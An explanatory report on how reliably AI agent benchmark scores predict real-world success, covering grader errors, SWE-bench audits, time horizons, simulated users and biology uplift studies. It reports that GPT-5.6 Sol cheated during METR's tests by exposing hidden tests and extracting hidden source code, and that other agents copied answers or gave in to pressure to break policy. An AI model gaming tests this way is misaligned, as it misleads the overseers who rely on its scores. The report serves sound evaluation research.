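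In March 2024, METR (formerly ARC Evals) set out a procedure for bringing out as much of an agent's capability as possible. Evaluators improve the agent on one set of tasks and then measure it on another. They separate failures that a small fix would remove, such as those caused by a prompt that cuts off the instructions, from failures with no obvious remedy. On the test tasks, they fix the first kind or count those runs as successes, and they count the second kind as failures. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way and called its recommendations informed guesses.

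Evaluators have recently put more weight on measuring how much elicitation adds. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting success over a range of budgets, stating the rules for feedback and resubmission, and comparing models at matched budgets. Kirgis and colleagues want evaluators to read the records of individual runs as well as the scores. When they did this for τ-Bench Airline, a customer-service benchmark, they found errors and ambiguities in the tasks that a larger token budget would not have fixed. These had lowered the agents' measured chance of succeeding five times out of five by nearly 50%.

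The 2024 guidelines also proposed two checks to run after an evaluation. First, another team could try to improve on the original team's score, and any improvement would give a minimum size for the elicitation gap. Second, evaluators could later compare the agent's actual performance with their projection. This would test the forecast more directly, but the result might come only after the developer had released the model.

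## Does the grader count what a user would count as success?

In the login example, the grader passed repairs that locked out some customers, and engineers later threw those repairs away. These were false passes, which are attempts the grader accepts but the user would reject. A false failure happens when the grader rejects an attempt the user would accept.

If the true success rate is p, and the grader fails a share a of good attempts and passes a share b of bad ones, the measured rate is p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b. When a and b are both 10%, the measured rate is 18% for a true rate of 10%, 50% for a true rate of 50%, and 82% for a true rate of 90%.

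| True success rate | Measured success rate |
|---|---|
| 2% | 11.6% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 95% | 86% |

Suppose a grader wrongly passes 10% of failed attempts and wrongly fails 10% of successful ones. If the agent's true success rate is 50%, these errors cancel out. If it is 2%, most of the recorded successes are false, so even a slightly lenient grader can make the estimate of a rare ability far too high. If it is 95%, about two thirds of the recorded failures are false, and even a perfect agent would score only 90%.

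### Would the maintainers accept the patch?

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real faults from 12 open-source projects and uses automatic tests to grade each patch (a proposed code change). In March 2026, METR compared those grades with the decisions of maintainers, the people who decide which patches a project merges. Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 of the faults. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, and METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each one.

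The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this strictness or inconsistency, METR divided each model's merge rate by 68%. If a model's patches pass the tests on 60 of 100 faults and the maintainers accept 34, the unadjusted gap is 26 percentage points. Dividing 34% by 68% gives an adjusted merge rate of 50%, which reduces the gap to 10 points. The test score needs no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

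In the study, the average gap between the share of the models' attempts that passed the tests and the share that maintainers would have merged was 35 percentage points before the adjustment and 24 after it. Those two figures imply that about 58% of attempts passed and maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

The unadjusted rate is the better forecast for someone whose patches will go to reviewers like these. The adjusted rate compares AI patches with human ones and assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI patches as often as good human patches. It also depends on the 68%, which comes from only 47 human patches and has a typical error of about 7 points. METR's intervals don't include this error. Moving the 68% up or down by that much would put the adjusted gap between about 20 and 27 points.

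Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't fix the fault, some broke other code, and others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. GPT-5 did much worse on code quality than the Claude models, and the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality. The gap would be smaller for a user who wants a quick private fix and doesn't care about style. METR also tried counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. Under this looser standard, the unadjusted gap fell from 35 points to 24, but the adjusted results barely changed because more of the human patches also passed.

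The evidence that the gap is growing is weak. Adjusted merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In one project, scikit-learn, the gap seemed to shrink.

The gap appears in all three projects, at 18 points in scikit-learn, 23 in Sphinx and 43 in pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so some of the variation between projects may come from differences between reviewers.

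Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review, so METR does not claim that agents are fundamentally unable to write acceptable patches. Better prompting might fix many quality problems. The maintainers also worked without continuous integration (the automatic checks that normally run on each change), and METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the size of the gap for current models is unknown. METR says the result makes it slightly less surprising that AI tools slowed developers in its earlier field study.

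### Wrong patches that pass

Maintainers ask for more than correctness, but *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) looked only for patches that behave wrongly. It added tests for code that the SWE-bench Verified tests had missed, then generated plausible but wrong patches and added further tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 19.8% of the patches from the top 30 agents that had passed the original tests. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

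Earlier estimates were lower. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which an average of 7.8% of passing patches were wrong.

Some of the difference may come from stronger tests that reject good patches. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), Yu and colleagues found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on details of the original human patch. They revised or removed those tests before calculating the 19.8%, but some similar tests may remain.

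Adding tests can only lower a score, and relaxing them can only raise it, so a change in the score doesn't prove that the old tests were wrong. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) relaxes tests that seem too strict, so it uses controls to measure how many extra patches pass simply because a test is weaker.

### Correct patches that fail

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported on 138 of the benchmark's problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found that at least 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws in the tests or the description that could make a correct solution fail.

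In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't named in the task description, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. For example, one problem's tests cover three faults, but its description covers only one, in a mathematical function.

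OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, so if all the others are sound, 16% of the 500 are flawed.

METR found far fewer false failures. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 faults, and found valid patches for only one fault. But METR didn't choose those patches at random, and one in 27 is compatible with a false-failure rate of up to about 19%. Correcting for the observed rate hardly changed METR's main result.

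Models can also pass a flawed test by remembering the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the name from the software's release notes. A higher score on such problems is weak evidence that a model can fix faults that nobody has fixed yet.

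OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review followed by a researcher's judgment found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and that engineers found 249. For 9.4% of all tasks, the engineers named weak tests more often than any other fault, so most of the broken tasks had a different main fault, such as overly strict tests or missing requirements.

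*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of 100 random tasks, instead found that lenient tests were the most common problem. One task's tests, though, require a bug. They pass only if an "is not one of" check returns false for the number 3 and the list 5, 3.14159, 4, even though 3 is not in the list. The audit used Claude to analyse the tasks, which may partly explain the different result.

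### Agents that work in browsers and on desktops

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two language models judged every run, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including all the runs the models disagreed on.

| Benchmark | Failures audited | Successes marked as failures | Broken tasks |
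|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 |

Overall, 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong, with a 95% interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. In WebArena, an agent correctly listed five book recommendations, but the grader failed it because its answer didn't match the expected text. One OSWorld task required the battery percentage on a machine that had no battery data.

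If an agent passes 40 of 100 runs and these error rates apply, about 6 of its 60 failures were actually successes and about 3 were on impossible tasks. Its success rate on the possible tasks is then about 48%. But Dong and colleagues audited only failures, and false passes could cancel some or all of that increase.

How common such false passes are seems to depend on the benchmark. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that a manual check of every run the OSWorld-Verified scripts passed in its experiments found no false passes. The scripts did wrongly fail some runs, including one in which the agent finished the job by typing commands instead of clicking through the program. In *VeriCUA* (2026), a new grader passed 28 OSWorld runs that the official grader had failed, and the official grader was wrong in about 18 of them.

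*Veritas* (2026), by contrast, found that the official graders of six benchmarks were more often too lenient than too strict. On 27 of the 82 tasks it audited in Agents' Last Exam, the grader accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. One grader accepted a medical analysis in which random numbers had replaced the patients' survival times.

Researchers probably disagree partly because they search for errors in different ways. *Veritas* feeds wrong answers to graders and so finds graders that accept them. Researchers who reread failed runs find correct work that the graders rejected. To estimate the net error, an evaluator has to check both passes and failures.

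People also scrutinize disappointing results more than good ones. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a coding benchmark whose creators found 28 defects in their graders, of which 24 caused false failures and 2 caused false passes. In all but one case, they had first blamed the model.

Human verdicts are also an imperfect standard. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert judged 8 of 30 web-browsing runs to be failures, although an earlier benchmark had treated all 30 as successes.

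### A grader that checked its own answer

A fault in the grading software can affect almost every task at once. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) studies τ-bench, where agents handle customer requests by changing records in a database. The grader resets the database, carries out the correct solution, and compares the result with the state the agent left. It then leaves the database in the state that solution produced.

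The benchmark's own software is unaffected, because it uses the result of that first comparison. Chen's software graded each conversation again after it had ended. By then the database held the correct solution, so the grader compared that solution with itself, and an agent that changed nothing and said goodbye could pass the database check.

Chen replayed the recorded actions of 4,320 conversations on a clean database, and the success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. Each of the four agents lost 24 to 34 percentage points. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from first to third, although its original lead was too small to be meaningful.

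Evaluators can catch many of these faults before testing any agent by running the grader on attempts with known outcomes. The grader should pass the reference solution and, if the task requires a change, fail an attempt that does nothing.

### When cheating leaves the rate undefined

Even when a grader works as intended, the evaluator must decide how to count runs in which the agent cheats. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, of which 30 succeed honestly, 40 fail honestly and 30 involve cheating. Its success rate is 30% if the evaluator counts the cheating runs as failures, 60% if the evaluator counts them as successes, and 43% if the evaluator discards them.

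METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model submitted intermediate answers containing code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

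| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The runs in which the model cheated don't show how often it would have succeeded honestly. Counting them as failures assumes it never would have, which probably makes the estimate too low unless METR missed a lot of cheating.

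Discarding the runs avoids biasing the estimate only if cheating is unrelated to task difficulty. An agent may well cheat most on the tasks it can't solve, and the remaining runs would then make it look too capable. Discarding runs also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

How to score a run in which the agent cheats depends partly on the user. If an agent tampers with the password tests, the website owner still has a faulty login, so the run is a failure. For a security evaluator, an agent that breaks into its own test environment has shown a skill that could be dangerous elsewhere. The evaluator should record the cheating separately, because marking the run as a failure would hide it.

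METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, but based this conclusion on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the general trend in AI progress.

### What reading the transcripts adds

The transcript, a record of the agent's instructions, actions and results, often reveals cheating, a broken task or a faulty grader that a pass-or-fail verdict doesn't show. Kirgis and colleagues cite agents that found the answers to security challenges in blog posts, and others that copied a software fix from a later version of the project. They also cite overly strict limits on numerical answers in CORE-Bench, which caused a 17% underestimate of Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy.

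How an agent succeeded matters, despite the objection that any success should count, because evaluators use a benchmark to predict performance on new tasks. An agent that copied its answer from a blog post won't find a similar post about a fault that nobody has described.

To find the faulty τ-Bench Airline tasks mentioned earlier, Kirgis and colleagues began with tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which more capable agents did relatively worse. Two language models then read the transcripts of failed runs, the airline's policy and the answer key, and judged whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. The researchers checked every task by hand.

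They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. The answer key contradicted the airline's policy in nine, the instructions were ambiguous in eight, and the other eight had database or grading errors. Without those tasks, the 13 agents' average chance of succeeding in all five attempts at a task rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. These averages imply a rate of less than 2% on the faulty tasks.

The 40% may still be too high or too low. The faulty tasks might have been harder than the others even after a repair. The search also concentrated on failures, so it would have missed most false passes.

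Language models can't yet check tasks for faults on their own. Of the 25 tasks that the researchers identified as faulty, GPT-5 marked 23 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked 24, but they also raised 12 and 9 false alarms, respectively. Human reviewers disagree too. A separate manual review by Amazon researchers marked 24 tasks, including 20 of the 25.

Incomplete transcripts make the reviews less reliable. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots from their computer-use runs, one of their two model judges found 8 false failures instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10.

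Reviewers also have to compare what they find in each run with whether that run was graded as a pass. If an agent cheats only in runs that fail anyway, the cheating doesn't inflate its score.

Transcripts can also reveal deployment risks that a correct score leaves out. On 13 of the sound airline tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break company policy, for example by giving an undeserved refund. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash were about equally likely to complete a benchmark task in all five attempts, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often. An airline whose customers often argue would probably get much worse results from GPT-4 Turbo than from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

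## How well do test scores predict results in real work?

Even with a perfect grader, a test success rate can poorly predict how often a deployed agent succeeds, because people give deployed agents different tasks from those in the test. In the login example, the agent started with the information that the site accepted empty passwords. A real website owner might write only that logins have been odd since Tuesday. The agent would have to ask the owner what happened, find out whether a colleague changed the code that day, and avoid locking out customers in the meantime.

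*AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark of 94 tasks built from companies' own requirements, describes how production work differs from most tests. Clients make vague requests and leave some constraints unstated. The information needed is scattered across documents, the job requires expertise that the request doesn't mention, and experts judge the result.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges other differences between METR's test tasks and real work. None of the tasks involves working with or against other agents. Few penalize a single mistake or limit a resource that the agent has to use carefully, and the environment usually changes only when the agent changes it.

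Most of these differences make the test easier than the job, but some make it harder. Kirgis and colleagues note that web-browsing agents can all get stuck on the same pop-ups and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots. A company that connects its agent directly to its own systems would avoid these obstacles, so the agent might succeed more often than it did in the test.

### How long a task can an agent complete?

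METR's time horizon is probably the best-known attempt to give test scores a meaning outside the test. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR also calculates the length for an 80% success rate.

In the original version, Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and timed skilled people on most of them. The length of a task, t, is the geometric mean of the successful times. They then ran each agent about eight times on every task and fitted this curve:

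success probability = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the probability is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon was usually four to six times shorter. For an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes, the curve looks like this:

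| Time a skilled person needs | Agent's predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 88% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 64% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 36% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

These are averages over many tasks of the same length. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. Someone with a single two-hour job therefore can't assume that GPT-5 has a 50% chance of completing it.

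Many companies need much higher reliability. Extending the curve in the table would put the 99% horizon at about 35 seconds, but that estimate would be of little use. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, for example, even a perfect agent could not reach a 99% success rate.

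When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its measurements in May 2026, it warned that time horizons measured above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The time horizon is therefore least informative for the most capable agents.

Horizons also depend heavily on the type of work. In follow-up research, METR found similar horizons for maths and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, where agents read a screen and operate programs. An agent with a two-hour horizon on software would have a horizon of one to three minutes on visual computer use. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

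### Messier tasks

To find out how much messiness matters, Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness". A task gets one point for each kind that applies, such as when the agent has to coordinate with something in real time, can't easily return to the starting state, or has to ration a limited resource. Among tasks of similar length, each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower.

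The tasks averaged 3.2 messiness points, and none had more than 8. The researchers thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. If the relationship stayed linear, the success rate on a 12-point task would be about 70 percentage points lower than on an average task of the same length. That is impossible for an agent that succeeds half the time on the average task, because its success rate would fall below zero. The result suggests that test scores are too high for very messy work, but it can't show by how much.

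The 8 points may also overestimate the effect, because the researchers chose kinds of messiness they expected to be hard for the models of the time.

Agents' progress looked similar on cleaner and messier tasks. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates in both groups rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025. Scores on the cleaner tasks were therefore a good guide to how fast agents were improving at somewhat messier ones, though these scores overstated how often agents succeeded at the messier tasks.

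### Contractors' hours and maintainers' minutes

Kwa and colleagues also tried three models on five real issues from one of METR's code repositories, splitting one of the issues in two. Maintainers graded each solution as if reviewing a colleague's work, with 1 for a change they could merge as it was, 0.75 for one with only minor blemishes, and 0 for one that needed a fundamental rewrite. The table gives the results for OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the three models.

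| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | o1's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 0.88 |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0 |
| 9, first part | 235 minutes | Not measured | 0 |
| 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 0.85 |
| 10 | 20 minutes | Not measured | 0 |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0 |

Contractors who didn't know the code took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. (On issue 8, the contractor's solution also needed changes before anyone could merge it.)

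The forecast therefore depends heavily on whose completion times are used. The 50% horizon of o1 was about 39 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of around eight minutes, so it should have handled nearly all of the five-minute issues. It failed completely on one of the three, and on both of the 20-minute issues. The contractors' times, which METR has for only four of the six tasks, were all longer than o1's horizon. By that measure, one would expect roughly the mixture of successes and failures seen on those four. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

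Issue 11 required simple comments in ten files. A maintainer needed less than five minutes, but the three models failed in all of their roughly 30 runs. The models usually knew the tools, which the contractors sometimes didn't, but they struggled with the amount of context needed to work in a real codebase.

Six tasks from one repository are very little evidence, and the models are old. But the gap between contractors' and maintainers' completion times is large enough to affect how a manager should read a time horizon. A task that takes a contractor two hours could take someone who knows the code 7 to 24 minutes. METR recommends thinking of its two-hour tasks as what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours.

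### Benchmarks made from paid work

Benchmarks can give very different results even when they all use work that people do for money. OpenAI's GDPval (2025) takes its tasks from 44 occupations, and professionals compare the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The best model at launch won or tied in just under half of the comparisons. The Remote Labor Index (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of 240 freelance projects, and the best agent at launch completed 2.5% of them to an acceptable standard.

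Those scores date from autumn 2025, and models have improved a lot since. The contrast is still useful because the two benchmarks appeared within weeks of each other, so progress in AI can't explain it.

Much of the difference comes from the tasks. A GDPval task includes a detailed brief and the necessary files, and the result is usually a document, spreadsheet or set of slides. The Remote Labor Index includes whole projects in areas like architecture, animation and game design. These projects took freelancers nearly 30 hours on average, and one can fail because one of its many files is missing or faulty.

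The two percentages also measure different things. On GDPval, a second expert exactly as good as the first would win half of the comparisons that weren't ties, so a score near 50% means rough equality with an expert, not that half of the work is usable. An AI's report might lose to an excellent human report and still be good enough to send to a client, or beat a poor one and still be useless. The Remote Labor Index measures how often a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's, so an equally good freelancer would score close to 100%.

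The Remote Labor Index score is closer than the GDPval score to the success rate someone would get by handing a deployed agent a complete project. GDPval's tasks are more relevant to someone who wants a first draft of a well-defined document, but its score isn't the share of drafts that person could use. Real clients can also ask for revisions, which neither benchmark allows.

Knowing what a job pays doesn't replace testing an agent on similar work. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of about 1,400 freelance software jobs worth more than $1 million in total, OpenAI found no correlation between how much a job paid and how often a model succeeded.

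### Simulated customers and real ones

Customer-service agents are especially hard to test because the customer's replies depend on what the agent does. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of evaluation. A fixed benchmark gives every model the same messages. In a simulation, a second language model plays the user, so each conversation depends on both models. In an A/B test, a company gives two versions of its system to different groups of real users. A model may therefore face different messages in each kind of evaluation, which can change its success rate.

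*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real users on 18 online-shopping tasks from τ-bench. GPT-4o was the agent throughout and also played the simulated customer. The real customers, recruited in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, read the same instructions and chatted with the agent.

The researchers chose 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, ranging from tasks the agent had failed in all five simulated runs to tasks it had succeeded at in all five. The simulated success rate across these tasks was therefore exactly 50%. With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, so the simulation looks quite accurate.

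But the simulation underestimated success on some tasks and overestimated it on others, and these errors partly cancel out in the overall figure. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 0%, the agent succeeded with 30.8% of the real customers. On tasks with a simulated rate of 60%, it succeeded with 39.0%. The average gap across the six levels of simulated success was 15.1 percentage points, about three times the gap between the overall rates.

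Some of the gap on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the researchers chose them. An agent with a 20% chance of success fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so the agent probably had some chance of completing some of the tasks in the 0% group with a simulated customer. This can't explain the result for the 60% group, although the simulated rate for that group is also uncertain because it comes from five runs on each of three tasks.

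The real success rate also depended on the customer's dialect. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap was wider among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% and 33.4%, though only 22 participants in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English. A company whose customers differ from the simulated ones could get a very different success rate with the same agent.

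Evaluators can't fix this just by choosing a newer model to play the customer. On all 115 retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated customers were more polite than real ones and asked more questions, and a cooperative customer may make the agent's job easier.

The participants were following instructions and had no money at stake, so even this experiment isn't a deployment. But because it keeps the tasks, database and grader the same, it shows that changing only the customer can cause large errors.

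### What happens when people work with AI

Studies of AI in real workplaces measure outcomes that matter, but most of them measure the performance of people who use AI. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each of 246 tasks in open-source projects the developers knew well. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the developers had expected to be 24% faster with it.

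METR's follow-up with newer tools pointed towards a speed-up, but METR didn't consider the estimate reliable. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part and others held back tasks they might have had to do without it. The missing tasks were probably often those where AI helps most, which would make the measured benefit too small.

Other studies count what developers produce. He et al. (July 2026) report that pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer reached 2.09 times the baseline. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) find that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%. If both figures applied to the same developers, each release would involve about twice as much coding activity as before. A company would then measure a much larger gain from AI by counting coding activity than by counting releases.

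None of these results gives an agent's success rate. Suppose a developer needs 60 minutes to repair a fault by hand. The developer tries the agent first, spends some time instructing it and checking its work, and does the repair by hand if the agent fails. The table shows three combinations of success rate and time spent on the agent that each average about 71 minutes, 19% longer than doing the repair by hand from the start.

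| Time spent instructing and checking the agent | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6% |
| 30 minutes | 31% |
| 45 minutes | 56% |

The same slowdown could occur with an agent that almost never works or with one that works more than half the time. A speed-up is just as hard to interpret. To measure the agent's success rate, a researcher would have to record each attempt and whether the developer used the result.

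### What deployers measure

Companies that run agents are best placed to compare test scores with real outcomes, but few seem to have the data. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use. Fifteen had no benchmark (a set of tasks with expected outputs) and relied instead on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring of the live system. So at most five teams had a benchmark score to compare with live results.

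The teams had practical reasons for this. Regulated industries have little public data, so experts have to write and label the examples, which took some teams months. One company adapts its agent to each client's tools and local way of speaking, so a benchmark made for one client wouldn't suit the next.

Outcomes are also slow to arrive. A mistake by an AI agent that handles insurance may show up only when the company loses money or a patient's approval is delayed. By then the company may have changed the model or the prompts, so the result no longer describes the company's current agent.

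Even a company with good records might not know how often its agent succeeds without help. In the survey, 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% of respondents relied on people to check the agent's work. If an engineer corrects an agent's faulty repair before it reaches the website, the agent has failed, but the customer sees a success because the outcome also reflects the engineer's work.

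These percentages are rough because only 31 people answered the question about evaluation methods, and Pan and colleagues collected their data partly through their own professional networks. The data come from April to November 2025, so practice may have changed since.

### The nearest thing to a paired study

Nobody seems to have published a study in 2026 that estimates an agent's success rate before deployment and then measures its success rate on the same kind of task in real use. The available comparisons use correlations, rankings or customer ratings.

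*A/B Agent* (2026) describes an agent that proposes strategies for a company to try in A/B tests. A separate language model scored the proposals, and its correctness scores had a correlation of 0.742 with the live test results. When one strategy helped and another did harm, the helpful one had the higher correctness score about 88% of the time. The scores are useful for deciding what to try first, but neither a high correlation nor a correct ranking shows that forecasts are calibrated.

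*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) argues that benchmarks should be judged by their predictive validity, which it defines as the correlation between agents' rankings on the test sample and their rankings on other data. Predictive validity would be a better guide for buyers than the average score alone, but it has the same limitation.

The closest match comes from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained its own model to replace GPT-5.4 in customer service for food deliveries. The researchers tested each of six versions on 559 simulated cases. To pass, the agent had to take the required steps, do nothing that company policy prohibits, and leave the order records in the right state. Each version then served some real customers while GPT-5.4 served the others, and the researchers compared their shares of four- and five-star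 ratings.

| Version | Success in simulation | Customer satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| V0 | 93.0% | 4.6 points lower |
| V1 | 93.1% | 8.0 points lower |
| V2 | 94.6% | 4.9 points lower |
| V3 | 95.3% | 3.1 points lower |
| V4 | 95.2% | 0.3 points higher |
| V5 | 94.1% | 1.7 points higher |

The simulation only weakly predicted these ratings. GPT-5.4 passed 96.8% of the simulated cases, more than any of the six versions, but customers rated the last two versions about as highly as GPT-5.4. V5 did worse than V3 in simulation but got better ratings from customers. Across the six versions, the correlation between simulation results and customer ratings is about 0.5, which could easily be chance with so few points.

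Noise may explain some of the mismatch. Few customers leave a rating, and the published significance tests imply that the differences they cover have a typical error of about 2 points. The company also changed the software around the model between versions, though it did so for GPT-5.4 at the same time.

A score that combined the simulation with an inspection of the simulated conversations did somewhat better. It rose with every version and had a correlation of about 0.7 with satisfaction. The inspection checked for problems such as poor service and policy breaches, even in conversations that ended with the right result.

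However, satisfaction ratings don't measure how often the agent succeeds. A customer may give one star because the courier was late, even if the agent did everything correctly, or five stars for a refund that company policy didn't allow. Jiang and colleagues warn that simulation results don't extrapolate to satisfaction among real customers, so they test each new version online before it replaces the old one. To check whether the 94.1% matched V5's success rate with real customers, they would also have to judge a random sample of its real conversations by the same rules as the simulated ones.

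## Have proxy tests of dangerous abilities matched complete tasks?

Evaluators of dangerous abilities can't check their tests against real outcomes, because nobody can ethically let people try to make a biological weapon and count how many succeed. They test safer tasks instead and try to make them as close to the real one as they can.

Evaluators often start with written questions, which are quick to run and can cover a whole field. Subtasks, such as a single hacking puzzle or one laboratory procedure, are closer to the complete task. The closest tests are complete simulations and harmless stand-ins, such as an attack on a simulated company network or the production of a virus that can't cause disease. Drawing conclusions about a real attack from even these tests requires assuming that the results carry over to real conditions.

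Models sometimes refuse dangerous tasks, and Kirgis and colleagues point out that evaluators have counted these refusals as failures. A low score may therefore reflect a model's safeguards, which an attacker might get around, rather than a lack of ability.

### What written tests suggested about biology

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). But a model that answers such questions well may still be little help to a beginner.

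Early studies of biological risk from language models had mixed results. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes a 2023 study that had no comparison group and concluded that language models would make dangerous pathogens widely accessible. The RAND Corporation then randomly assigned 45 people to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The plans made with a model did not score significantly higher.

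By 2025, models were greatly improving novices' scores on written and computer-based tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with or without access to several leading models. The models multiplied the novices' odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), raising their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, while experts without models scored 22.2%.

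The comparison with experts is uneven, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had ample time. Only ten people answered the written questions. There was also one exception to the general improvement. On a long virology design task, novices with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%. Both groups had received the scientific paper that the task was based on, so the models may mainly have helped with finding information. (A missing part of the instructions and some refusals make that result less reliable.)

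### The laboratory trial

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. Zhang and colleagues used many of these models, so differences between models probably explain little of the difference in results.

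The participants worked for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions for reaching them, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from. The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

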